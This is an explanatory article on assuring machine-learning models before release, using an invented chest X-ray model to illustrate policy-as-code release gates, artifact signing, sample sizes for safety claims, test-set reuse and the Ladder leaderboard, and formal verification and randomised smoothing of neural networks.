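The X-ray developer is better placed than most, because hospitals archive their images whether or not they use a model. Suppose three of the eight hospitals have suitable archives. The board approves the model for those three only, and the software rejects images from anywhere else. The other five run the model in shadow mode, and each collects 100 cases of collapsed lung in about 20 days. When a hospital's results meet the limit, the board approves the model there too.

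Starting small leaves patients at the five waiting hospitals without the flags. It still requires substitute data at the start, and archived images may come from machines that the first three hospitals have since replaced.

### Writing the rules as code

With "policy as code", engineers keep governance rules in files that a program can execute. A policy engine, such as the widely used Open Policy Agent, reads the rules and the model's test results and reports whether the model complies. Because the rules are under version control, anyone can see who raised a limit from 10% to 12%, and when.

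The rule for releasing the X-ray model could look like this:

```
approved_hospitals = [1, 2, 3]

for each required check:
    refuse if its record is missing, expired or unsigned
    refuse if its record names other weights, data or code

for each slice in [whole group, each approved hospital]:
    u = upper_limit(misses, cases, confidence = 95%)
    refuse if u > 10%, and report slice, misses, cases, u

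refuse if false_alarms / healthy_images > 5%
otherwise send the results to the safety board
```

The first loop makes the gate "fail closed", meaning that missing evidence blocks a release just as bad evidence does. A single edit to the first line widens the scope, and the rule then requires results from the new hospital too. Nirujan and colleagues describe a framework by Butt and colleagues that applies such rules at every stage from data preparation to operation.

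A refusal should show the developer what to fix. Here it might read "hospital 8: 16 misses in 100 cases, upper limit 23%, permitted 10%". *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) describes the same practice for ordinary software releases, where each refusal comes with a record of the rule and the supporting evidence. One of its rules stops a new version from spreading beyond its first few users if the error rate is more than 2% above the old version's.

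In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose a gate for AI assistants that arrange hospital discharges and referrals. The gate can approve an action, send it back for revision, veto it or pass it to a person, and it gives a reason code for the last two. It turns vague clinical terms into measurements. For "hemodynamic instability", meaning dangerously poor circulation, it can check for a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg lasting more than 15 minutes. Hospitals may adjust such numbers only within declared ranges, and they cannot switch off the core rules. The researchers have tried the design on past patient records but not in live care.

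A program can also partly check the rules themselves. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a standard file of rules for each AI agent and a validator that blocks deployment if the file breaks the required format. Such a validator would flag a missing threshold but would accept a miss-rate limit of either 10% or 50%.

Few teams seem to work this way yet. In another study from the review, Zampetti and colleagues analysed 53,925 open-source repositories and found that simple tools for logging experiments were much more common than tools for checking models after deployment or monitoring drift. Tools that required developers to restructure their pipelines met more resistance.

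### Tying a result to the exact model

A test result is no use as evidence if the hospitals run a different file from the one the validator tested. Software can detect this with a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash. The validator signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nothing has changed since.

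*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash (integrity), that a certain process and set of inputs produced it (provenance), and that it has a certain property, such as a score on a test (property).

In the X-ray example, the developer would sign the integrity and provenance claims. The validator would sign a property claim for each hospital, giving the numbers of misses and cases and the hashes of the weights, the test data and the scoring program. The gate recomputes the hashes and refuses the model if any differ. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication. It also recommends checking again just before the software loads the model.

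A signed claim can still be false. If the validator's scoring program ignores crashes, the validator will sign a miss rate that is too low, and every hash will still match. CoSAI's remedy is to trust the signer of a false claim less in future. Logs of these records can also be tampered with. In the ClinGuard design, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this alone cannot stop an insider with enough access from cutting the log short or replacing it.

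### Where the standards stand

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 and formalised the signature format that June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers a list of hashes for weights, settings, datasets and other files. Support for custom fields, which might hold a validator's results, was planned but not yet available. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the chipmaker has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI ranks adoption at three levels. The first protects a file against tampering, the second traces the models it came from, and the third, which the X-ray gate needs, provides structured claims that software checks against a policy.

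Other standards cover inventories. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, and two formats for these lists can now also describe machine-learning models.

The first, CycloneDX, is an official standard whose second edition appeared in December 2025 (Ecma International, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification*, 2025). OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, describes fields for a metric, its value, the slice of data it covers and a confidence interval, so all nine miss rates of the X-ray model would fit. Even the guide's own example contains an error. It gives a language model a score of 58.2 on a general-knowledge test, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The interval must contain the score, but the guide seems to have built it around the 95% confidence level instead. Software that checked only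 whether each field was filled in would accept this entry, but a rule requiring the score to lie inside its interval would reject it.

The other format is SPDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports that contributors added 36 fields to it for AI models and datasets. ISO lists version 3.0 as a draft international standard that its members are reviewing (*Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0*). Version 3.1 reached its first release candidate in January 2026 and adds a section on safety, according to Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026).

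Governments have begun to specify what an inventory should contain. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements, including hashes of the model and datasets, where the data came from and the model's known limitations. The performance measures on the list concern security and operations, such as resistance to manipulation, uptime and response time. A hospital that asked for only the items on this list would learn what the X-ray model consists of, but might not learn how many collapsed lungs it misses.

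### What resists coding

Nirujan and colleagues describe a "policy-to-code gap" between principles such as fairness or safety and anything a developer can implement. People still do most of the translation by hand, interpreting each principle and choosing the numbers, and their interpretations of the same principle differ.

Fairness is hard to check partly for a mathematical reason. A model can have the same error rates at two hospitals, which seems fair, while its flags are much less reliable at one of them. In the X-ray example, suppose one hospital reads 100 images a day and another reads 400, with five collapsed lungs at each. At both, the model misses 10% of cases and raises false alarms on 5% of the other images. The smaller hospital gets about 4.5 correct flags and 4.8 false alarms a day, so nearly half the flags are right. The larger one gets the same number of correct flags but about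 19.8 false alarms, so fewer than a fifth are right. Radiologists there may well start ignoring the flags.

The conflict follows from how the rates are defined. If $p$ is the share of images showing the condition, $m$ the miss rate and $v$ the share of flags that are right, the false-alarm rate $f$ is

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

If two hospitals have the same $m$ and $v$ but a different $p$, then $f$ has to differ, unless every flag is right or the model finds no cases at all. The board can equalise any two of the three rates but must accept a difference in the third. People have to decide which difference patients and radiologists should live with, though software can calculate the consequences of each choice.

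The same goes for acceptable risk. A 10% limit allows 1,460 misses a year across the group. A 5% limit would halve that, but the developer might have to make the model flag less certain cases to meet it, which would mean more false alarms. No dataset shows how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one patient. Wu and colleagues call their cut-offs starting defaults, to be adjusted based on how often staff override the system and how often it catches a near miss, but somebody still has to decide how many overrides are too many.

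A pipeline can also run correctly while checking the wrong metric. Suppose the model has learned to spot the chest tubes used as treatment, and 80 of each hospital's 100 test cases already have one. It flags all 80 but misses four of the 20 untreated patients. Its overall miss rate is 4%, the upper limit stays below 10% and every signature is valid, so the gate passes the model. But the model misses 20% of the untreated patients, who are the patients it is meant to find, so the board should have counted only them.

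Harms that nobody anticipated have no metric. Suppose each flag moves an image to the top of the radiologists' list. At the permitted limits, the model raises about 134 flags a day, 98 of them false, and each flag delays the patients whose images are further down the list, perhaps including one with severe pneumonia. The model's miss rates would not show this delay. Once a radiologist notices it, the board can add a limit on waiting times for unflagged images.

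## Testing a model before release

Once the safety board has chosen a limit of 10% and a confidence level of 95%, the validator has to decide how many cases to test. A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence, because a model that misses a quarter of collapsed lungs will still find all ten in about one of every 18 tests of ten cases.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a model's true miss rate at one hospital is $p$. It finds any single case with probability $1-p$, so if the cases are independent, it finds all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. A test gives 95% confidence if a model at the limit would get through it at most 5% of the time:

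$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For the invented X-ray model, $p$ is 0.10 and the fraction is 28.4, so the validator needs 29 cases without a miss. Each hospital sees five cases a day, so it can collect 29 in six days. When $p$ is small, the validator needs about $3/p$ cases, because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3.

A model above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing this test. This does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains the distinction.

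A bad model tested at eight hospitals has eight chances to pass by luck. If its miss rate is just above 10% at every hospital, it has about a 32% chance of passing at one or more of them. To keep that chance below 5%, the validator can divide the 5% by eight and allow each hospital's test a 0.625% chance of passing such a model. Replacing 0.05 with 0.00625 in the formula gives 49 cases at each hospital, or ten days' worth.

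The stricter number matters if the board approves the model hospital by hospital, because each pass then puts the model into use at that hospital. If the model must pass at all eight hospitals before any of them uses it, 29 cases at each are enough, because a model that is bad at one hospital still has to pass that hospital's test.

Two X-rays of the same patient, taken a day apart, are not independent cases, so a test that counts them as two gives weaker evidence than it appears to. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that even small departures from independence can significantly change the conclusion.

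### When the model misses some cases

A rule that allows no misses rejects many good models. One that truly misses 5% of cases would pass the 29-case test only 23% of the time. The validator can instead allow a few misses in a larger test. The chance of at most $k$ misses in $n$ cases follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(\text{at most } k \text{ misses}) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

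With 100 cases and $p$ = 0.10, the chance of four or fewer misses is 2.4% and the chance of five or fewer is 5.8%, so the board's rule allows at most four. To report an upper limit on $p$ as well as a verdict, a program raises $p$ until the chance of seeing that few misses falls to 5%. The limit is 8.9% for four misses in 100 and 10.2% for five.

| Cases at one hospital | Days to collect | Misses allowed | Chance that a model with a 5% miss rate passes |
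|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 6 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 10 | 1 | 32% |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 44% |
| 200 | 40 | 12 | 80% |

In every row of the table, a model above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. Larger tests make good models less likely to fail, though the benefit is smaller than it appears in the table. With 200 cases at each hospital, a model that misses 5% everywhere would pass at all eight only about one time in six. To pass reliably, a developer needs a model well below the limit or many more cases.

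### Failures too rare to test for

The same formula requires impractically long tests when the permitted failure rate is very low. Aviation authorities require some aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

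The requirement is not excessive. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the main ways around the problem and found that none worked.

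One way to estimate a program's failure rate is to extrapolate from debugging. Programmers fix each bug as tests reveal it, and statisticians fit a curve to the falling failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended the curve and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

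Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers also can't show that versions are independent at very low failure rates without the enormous amount of testing that the method was supposed to avoid.

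Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a further billion is about one in a million. A good record on past projects helps only modestly. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives it a 92% chance of succeeding next time, far short of the certainty that aviation needs.

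*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) argues that the earlier message still held. Computers had become fast enough to simulate much longer tests, but the doubt then shifted to whether the simulator and the program that judged the answers were correct. The paper also rejects others' reports that the earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit on what a test can establish. That limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

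Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use but can process ten a second in a test, an expected wait of over a million years shrinks to 1.3 years. The X-ray software is closer to this case. Suppose the board also requires that a flag appear beside the wrong patient's name at most once in a million images. The validator would need three million images without an error, which the hospitals would take four years to produce. A computer could replay archived images much faster and check the names without a radiologist.

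### Using evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that testing can support a strong claim if the assessor already has good reason to believe it. Zhao and colleagues turned this into a method for self-driving cars, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what earlier evidence justifies, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target $\varepsilon$. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence.

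After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is at most $p$ is then

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where $\theta$ is the confidence in the target before the test. The formula assumes that a good car only just meets the target and that a bad one is only just worse than $p$, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

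Zhao and colleagues used a method that takes earlier evidence into account to calculate how much driving would support the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A widely cited RAND Corporation study, which ignored earlier evidence, had estimated that this would take 275 million miles without a death. With the new method, it would take 69 million miles given 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million given 10%.

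Once deaths occur, the method may no longer reduce the number of miles required. In an example with 43 deaths and a slightly stricter claim, it needs 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 5 billion under RAND's approach. No amount of driving without deaths can support a claim stricter than the engineering target, because the assessor stated no beliefs about rates below that target.

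The source of the 90% matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from a simple emergency-stop system, built without machine learning, that engineers can check by conventional means. There is rarely evidence that strong for a learned model on its own.

An assessor who treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start is also making an assumption. In Salako and Muhammad's example, that assessor needs 4,602 failure-free runs to claim a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 requests. Cautious assessors who accept only parts of the assumption need between 39,000 and 47,000.

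Evidence from one setting can also count towards another, though it counts for less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a car has driven safely in winter and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand scenarios driven safely in winter replace only about 120 summer ones. By the same reasoning, good results at three hospitals would shorten the test at a fourth but not replace it.

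How testers record failures also affects the assessment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares assessors who know whether a failure was a miss or a false alarm with assessors who know only that something failed. Under one set of prior beliefs, a single failure of known type removes all justified confidence, and no amount of failure-free operation restores it. An assessor with the less detailed record can regain confidence, so poorer records lead to a more favourable verdict.

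Regulators can also ask for a smaller claim at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the Airbus A320 as an example. Flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand flights, while the fleet had made over 62 million. Those tests cannot support a claim about the whole life of the fleet, but combined with evidence from development, they might support one about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Safe operation during those months then helps to justify a claim about the next six.

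### Tests that need no labelled answers

All the tests so far need a right answer for every case, which radiologists have to provide. Metamorphic testing, as software engineers call it, avoids this by checking how two of the model's answers relate to each other. Making an X-ray slightly brighter doesn't change whether the patient's lung is collapsed, so the model should flag both versions or neither. If it flags only one, it must be wrong about one of the two images, even if nobody knows which.

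Such tests can use all of the day's 2,000 images instead of only the 40 that show the condition. Suppose, in the invented example, the validator brightens each image by 5% and the flag changes on 30 of them. The model is wrong on one version of each of those images, so at least 30 of its 4,000 answers are wrong, and a radiologist can find out which by looking at only those 30 images. If no flag changes, the validator can conclude from the zero-failure formula, with 95% confidence, that brightening by 5% changes the flag on at most 0.15% of images.

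Tests of this kind can reveal errors, but that figure is not a miss rate, so it cannot show that a model meets the 10% limit. A model that never flags anything passes every test, and so does one that makes the same mistake on both versions of an image.

Someone also has to decide which changes are harmless. Trimming the top of a chest X-ray, for example, may remove the evidence of a small pocket of air, which often collects at the top of the lung. Other edits test a specific suspicion, such as that the model flags an image because it recognises a chest tube. A validator can digitally paint out the tube and see whether the flag disappears. The result is informative only if the painting leaves no marks that the model might react to.

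A validator can also give the same image to several models, as DeepXplore did. If the models disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree on a wrong answer, especially if their developers used similar training images. Knight and Leveson found shared mistakes even among 27 programs that were written separately.

These methods sometimes find little that ordinary tests miss. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with deliberately damaged networks, slightly altered images exposed only two more faulty versions than the standard test images did.

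### Shifted and corrupted images

A validator with labelled images can also damage them, for instance by adding blur or noise, and keep the labels. Increasing the damage in steps shows the level at which performance breaks down. In the invented example, suppose the model misses four of a hospital's 100 cases on the original images, four with light blur, nine with medium blur and 31 with heavy blur. By the board's rule, the model passes only on the original and lightly blurred images. The board could have the software mark anything blurrier as "not analysed", and could count misses among those images by the same rule it uses for other images set aside.

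Damaged copies of an image do not count as additional cases. Suppose the validator makes five versions of each of the 100 images and the model misses the same four patients every time. The correct upper limit on the miss rate is 8.9%, because the validator has tested only 100 patients. Treating the results as 20 misses in 500 would wrongly lower the limit to 5.8%.

Some models fail such tests completely, as a malware detector did when Anisetti and colleagues tested it against a pass mark of 95%. This result comes from one detector under deliberate attack, so it does not show how models cope with ordinary wear in a scanner or camera.

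Unintended changes in data can be large. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs, by following the original procedures. Models' accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. A validator who collects X-rays from the right hospitals by the right procedure may still get a misleading result if the images are a year old.

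### How a test set wears out

The sample-size formulas assume that the developer chose the model without knowing anything about the test cases. This assumption fails once the developer sees a score, changes the model and resubmits it.

Repeated attempts can let a bad model pass by chance, even if the developer learns nothing from them. A model that misses 10% of cases has a 2.4% chance of passing a 100-case test that allows at most four misses. If a developer submits 20 such models whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 38%.

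Detailed scores make the problem worse because a developer can use them to work out the answers. Suppose a test has 100 images, half of them showing a collapsed lung, and a developer submits 100 sets of random guesses. Nearly half of the sets will score above 50, with an average of about 54. If the developer keeps only these sets and takes a majority vote on each image, the combined answers will be right on about 70 images. On new images, the same method would still be right half the time.

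Keeping whatever scores well on a test can make the score misleading, even when developers don't submit random guesses. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a developer who submits $k$ models to a test of $n$ cases, choosing each in light of earlier scores, can move the score away from the truth by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. If the developer had fixed all the models in advance, the error would grow only with $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. For 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, ignoring constant factors, these errors are about 32% and 3%, respectively.

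### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a remedy for machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. The organiser reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the team's previous best. If $e_t$ is the error of submission $t$ on the test set and $\eta$ is a step size, the published score $R_t$ is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} e_t \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } e_t < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

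Suppose the step is 1% and a team's best published error is 9%. A submission with an error of 8.4% gets the reply "9%", as would a much worse one, while a submission with an error of 7.8% gets "8%". The random-guess attack fails because the team can no longer tell which guesses scored slightly above average. With steps of 1%, the published score can change only about a hundred times, however many models the team submits, so the team learns little from it.

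Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the published score stays within an amount proportional to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which grows very slowly with the number of submissions $k$. For $n = 10{,}000$ cases, again ignoring constants, this bound is about 12% after a thousand submissions and 13% after a million. With only the 800 collapsed lungs in the invented test set, it would be about 26% after a thousand submissions, which is too loose to help with a 10% limit.

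The Ladder did better in practice than it was guaranteed to. Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on the leaderboard used by Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions. Kaggle's scores quickly became inaccurate as submissions increased, while the Ladder's stayed close to the truth. On real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the two methods produced leaderboards with no statistically significant differences. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder did no harm there, but not that it helped.

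Teams can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Reporting several measures, as the X-ray gate does with its nine miss rates, can also weaken the protection. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the penalty for reusing test data can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, until the Ladder's advantage is gone.

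### How much reuse matters in practice

Real test sets have remained reliable under repeated use much better than the theory suggests they might. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that existing models that did better on the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images generally also did better on the new versions of those test sets.

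That paper explains that competing models make similar mistakes, so a thousand of them do not amount to a thousand separate attempts. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives another reason: a test with many possible answers is harder to exploit. ImageNet has a thousand categories, but the X-ray model has only two possible answers, so it lacks this protection. Its test set is also far smaller than ImageNet's 50,000 images.

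The reassuring results also have gaps. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every competing model on the test data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 40% of automatic searches for the best training settings settled on something worse than they had already found. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* describes simple attacks on four language-model benchmarks and concludes that developers should not rely on the Ladder's principle to keep reused tests reliable.

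For the X-ray model, the message "hospital 8: 16 misses in 100 cases" helps the developer fix the fault but also reveals information about the test set. The validator can therefore keep two test sets, one that provides detailed feedback and another that stays sealed until the final decision and returns only a pass or a fail. Kaggle divides its test data in much the same way between the public leaderboard and the final ranking. The hospitals also produce 800 new cases every 20 days, an advantage over most competitions, so the validator can retire a sealed set after a few uses, give it to the developer as training data and collect another.

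## Proving properties of a neural network

However many X-rays a validator tests, the model will meet others in use. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, it establishes that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

$X$ usually contains too many inputs to check one by one, so a program has to reason about whole ranges of them at once. Such programs are called verifiers.

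### A small proof by hand

Take an invented network with one input $x$, which lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons. Its output is

$$y = 1.5 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

The task is to prove that $y$ is always positive.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. Here each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting both from 1.5 gives a range for $y$ of −0.5 to 1.5, which includes negative numbers, so the proof fails even though the property is true. For $y$ to reach −0.5, both neurons would have to output 1 together, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once.

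A verifier can then branch, which means splitting the problem into smaller cases and bounding each one separately.

| Range of $x$ | $\max(0, x)$ | $\max(0, -x)$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Every allowed $x$ falls in one of the two halves, and $y$ is at least 0.5 in both, which completes the proof. Splitting at zero works because each neuron is then either off or passing its input through unchanged. With 300 neurons there can be about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of these states, so a verifier needs to avoid most of the splits.

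Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. On the range −1 to 1, $\max(0, x)$ never rises above the line $(x+1)/2$, and $\max(0, -x)$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. The two lines add up to 1, so $y$ is at least 0.5. Unlike plain intervals, these linear bounds reflect that both neurons depend on the same $x$. The best current verifiers combine linear bounds of this kind with branching.

A verifier can disprove a false property with a single counterexample. For instance, the claim that $y$ is always above 0.6 fails at $x = 1$. On a large network, the verifier may run out of time before it proves or disproves the property.

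### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It relied on a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which its developers were exploring replacing with 45 small networks that together took up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations could rule out a bad instruction between the simulated points.

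Each network had 300 neurons, while earlier verifiers had managed 10 to 20. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to split far fewer neurons into "on" and "off" cases. Its program searches for a counterexample and temporarily lets a neuron's output be inconsistent with its input. It repairs these inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

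Reluplex checked ten properties. Two of them required that a network never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks tested. Another limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks, in about 110 hours altogether, and ran out of time on four others.

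A counterexample to one property confirmed that a network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored instruction when the other aircraft was far away and slow. The developers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous instruction, so the property needed correcting.

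None of these proofs shows that the aircraft will miss each other. That also depends on how both move after the instruction, which Katz and colleagues left to later work.

### The 2026 competition

The collision-avoidance networks are now a standard test in an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 cases based on these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per case. The cases included a property that Reluplex had failed to resolve. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of the cases. All three tools used graphics processors, so hardware probably accounts for some of the improvement.

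Thirteen tools took part. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Nearly a third of the cases came from a single set of very small sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved every case in that set and 91% of the rest.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Time limit per case | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
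| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

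The number of parameters (weights and similar constants) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network was easier than the small transformers partly because some of its cases allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons fixed on or off. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than $\max(0, x)$. The benchmark's designers had removed the transformer cases that a simple method could prove, so 123 of 200 understates how often a proof succeeds on an ordinary image. In all 36 solved traffic-sign cases, the tools found a counterexample, and no tool proved any of those networks safe on any image.

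Large language models are far beyond what formal verification can currently handle. Zheng and colleagues describe "severe scalability and specification challenges" in applying it directly to these models.

Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but it then makes more mistakes. The competition report gives figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 out of 255 brightness steps in every pixel, classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% would stay correct under any such change. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

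### Mistakes by the verifiers

Verifiers are software and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One did so 955 times, largely because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, but the tool that came fourth overall also did so 94 times.

A claimed proof is harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. The tool ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while the winner reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had already filtered out most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose a verifier that reports false proofs. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until verifiers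 produce such proofs, anyone who wants a gate to accept a verifier's results has to qualify the verifier first, as with any other checking tool.

Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while a computer running the network rounds at every step. An output very close to the limit can therefore fall on one side of it in the proof and on the other in use.

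### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee instead, and works for a network of any design. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier $g$ from an ordinary classifier $f$. To classify an image, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often $f$ gives each answer.

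For a model with two possible answers, suppose that $f$ gives the winning answer on a noisy copy with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every altered image within a distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger distance from $p$ alone.

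Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling. In the invented hospital example, suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the X-ray model flags all 1,000 noisy copies of one image. The formula for a test without failures then gives 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.993, which makes $R$ about 1.23. If the model flags all 100,000 copies in a larger sample, $R$ rises only to 1.9.

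The developer can therefore claim, with 99.9% confidence, that no change to this image smaller than 1.23 would alter the smoothed model's answer. The claim does not apply to the original network, so the hospitals would have to run the smoothed version, with its many noisy copies of every image. The answer could also be wrong. If the smoothed model misses a collapsed lung, the guarantee means that changes smaller than 1.23 would not correct the error. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to two of the day's 2,000 guarantees could be false on average.

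A distance of 1.23 is also small. It is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, but spread evenly over an X-ray of a million pixels, it changes each pixel by about a third of one brightness step. Larger images tolerate more noise, which allows a larger distance.

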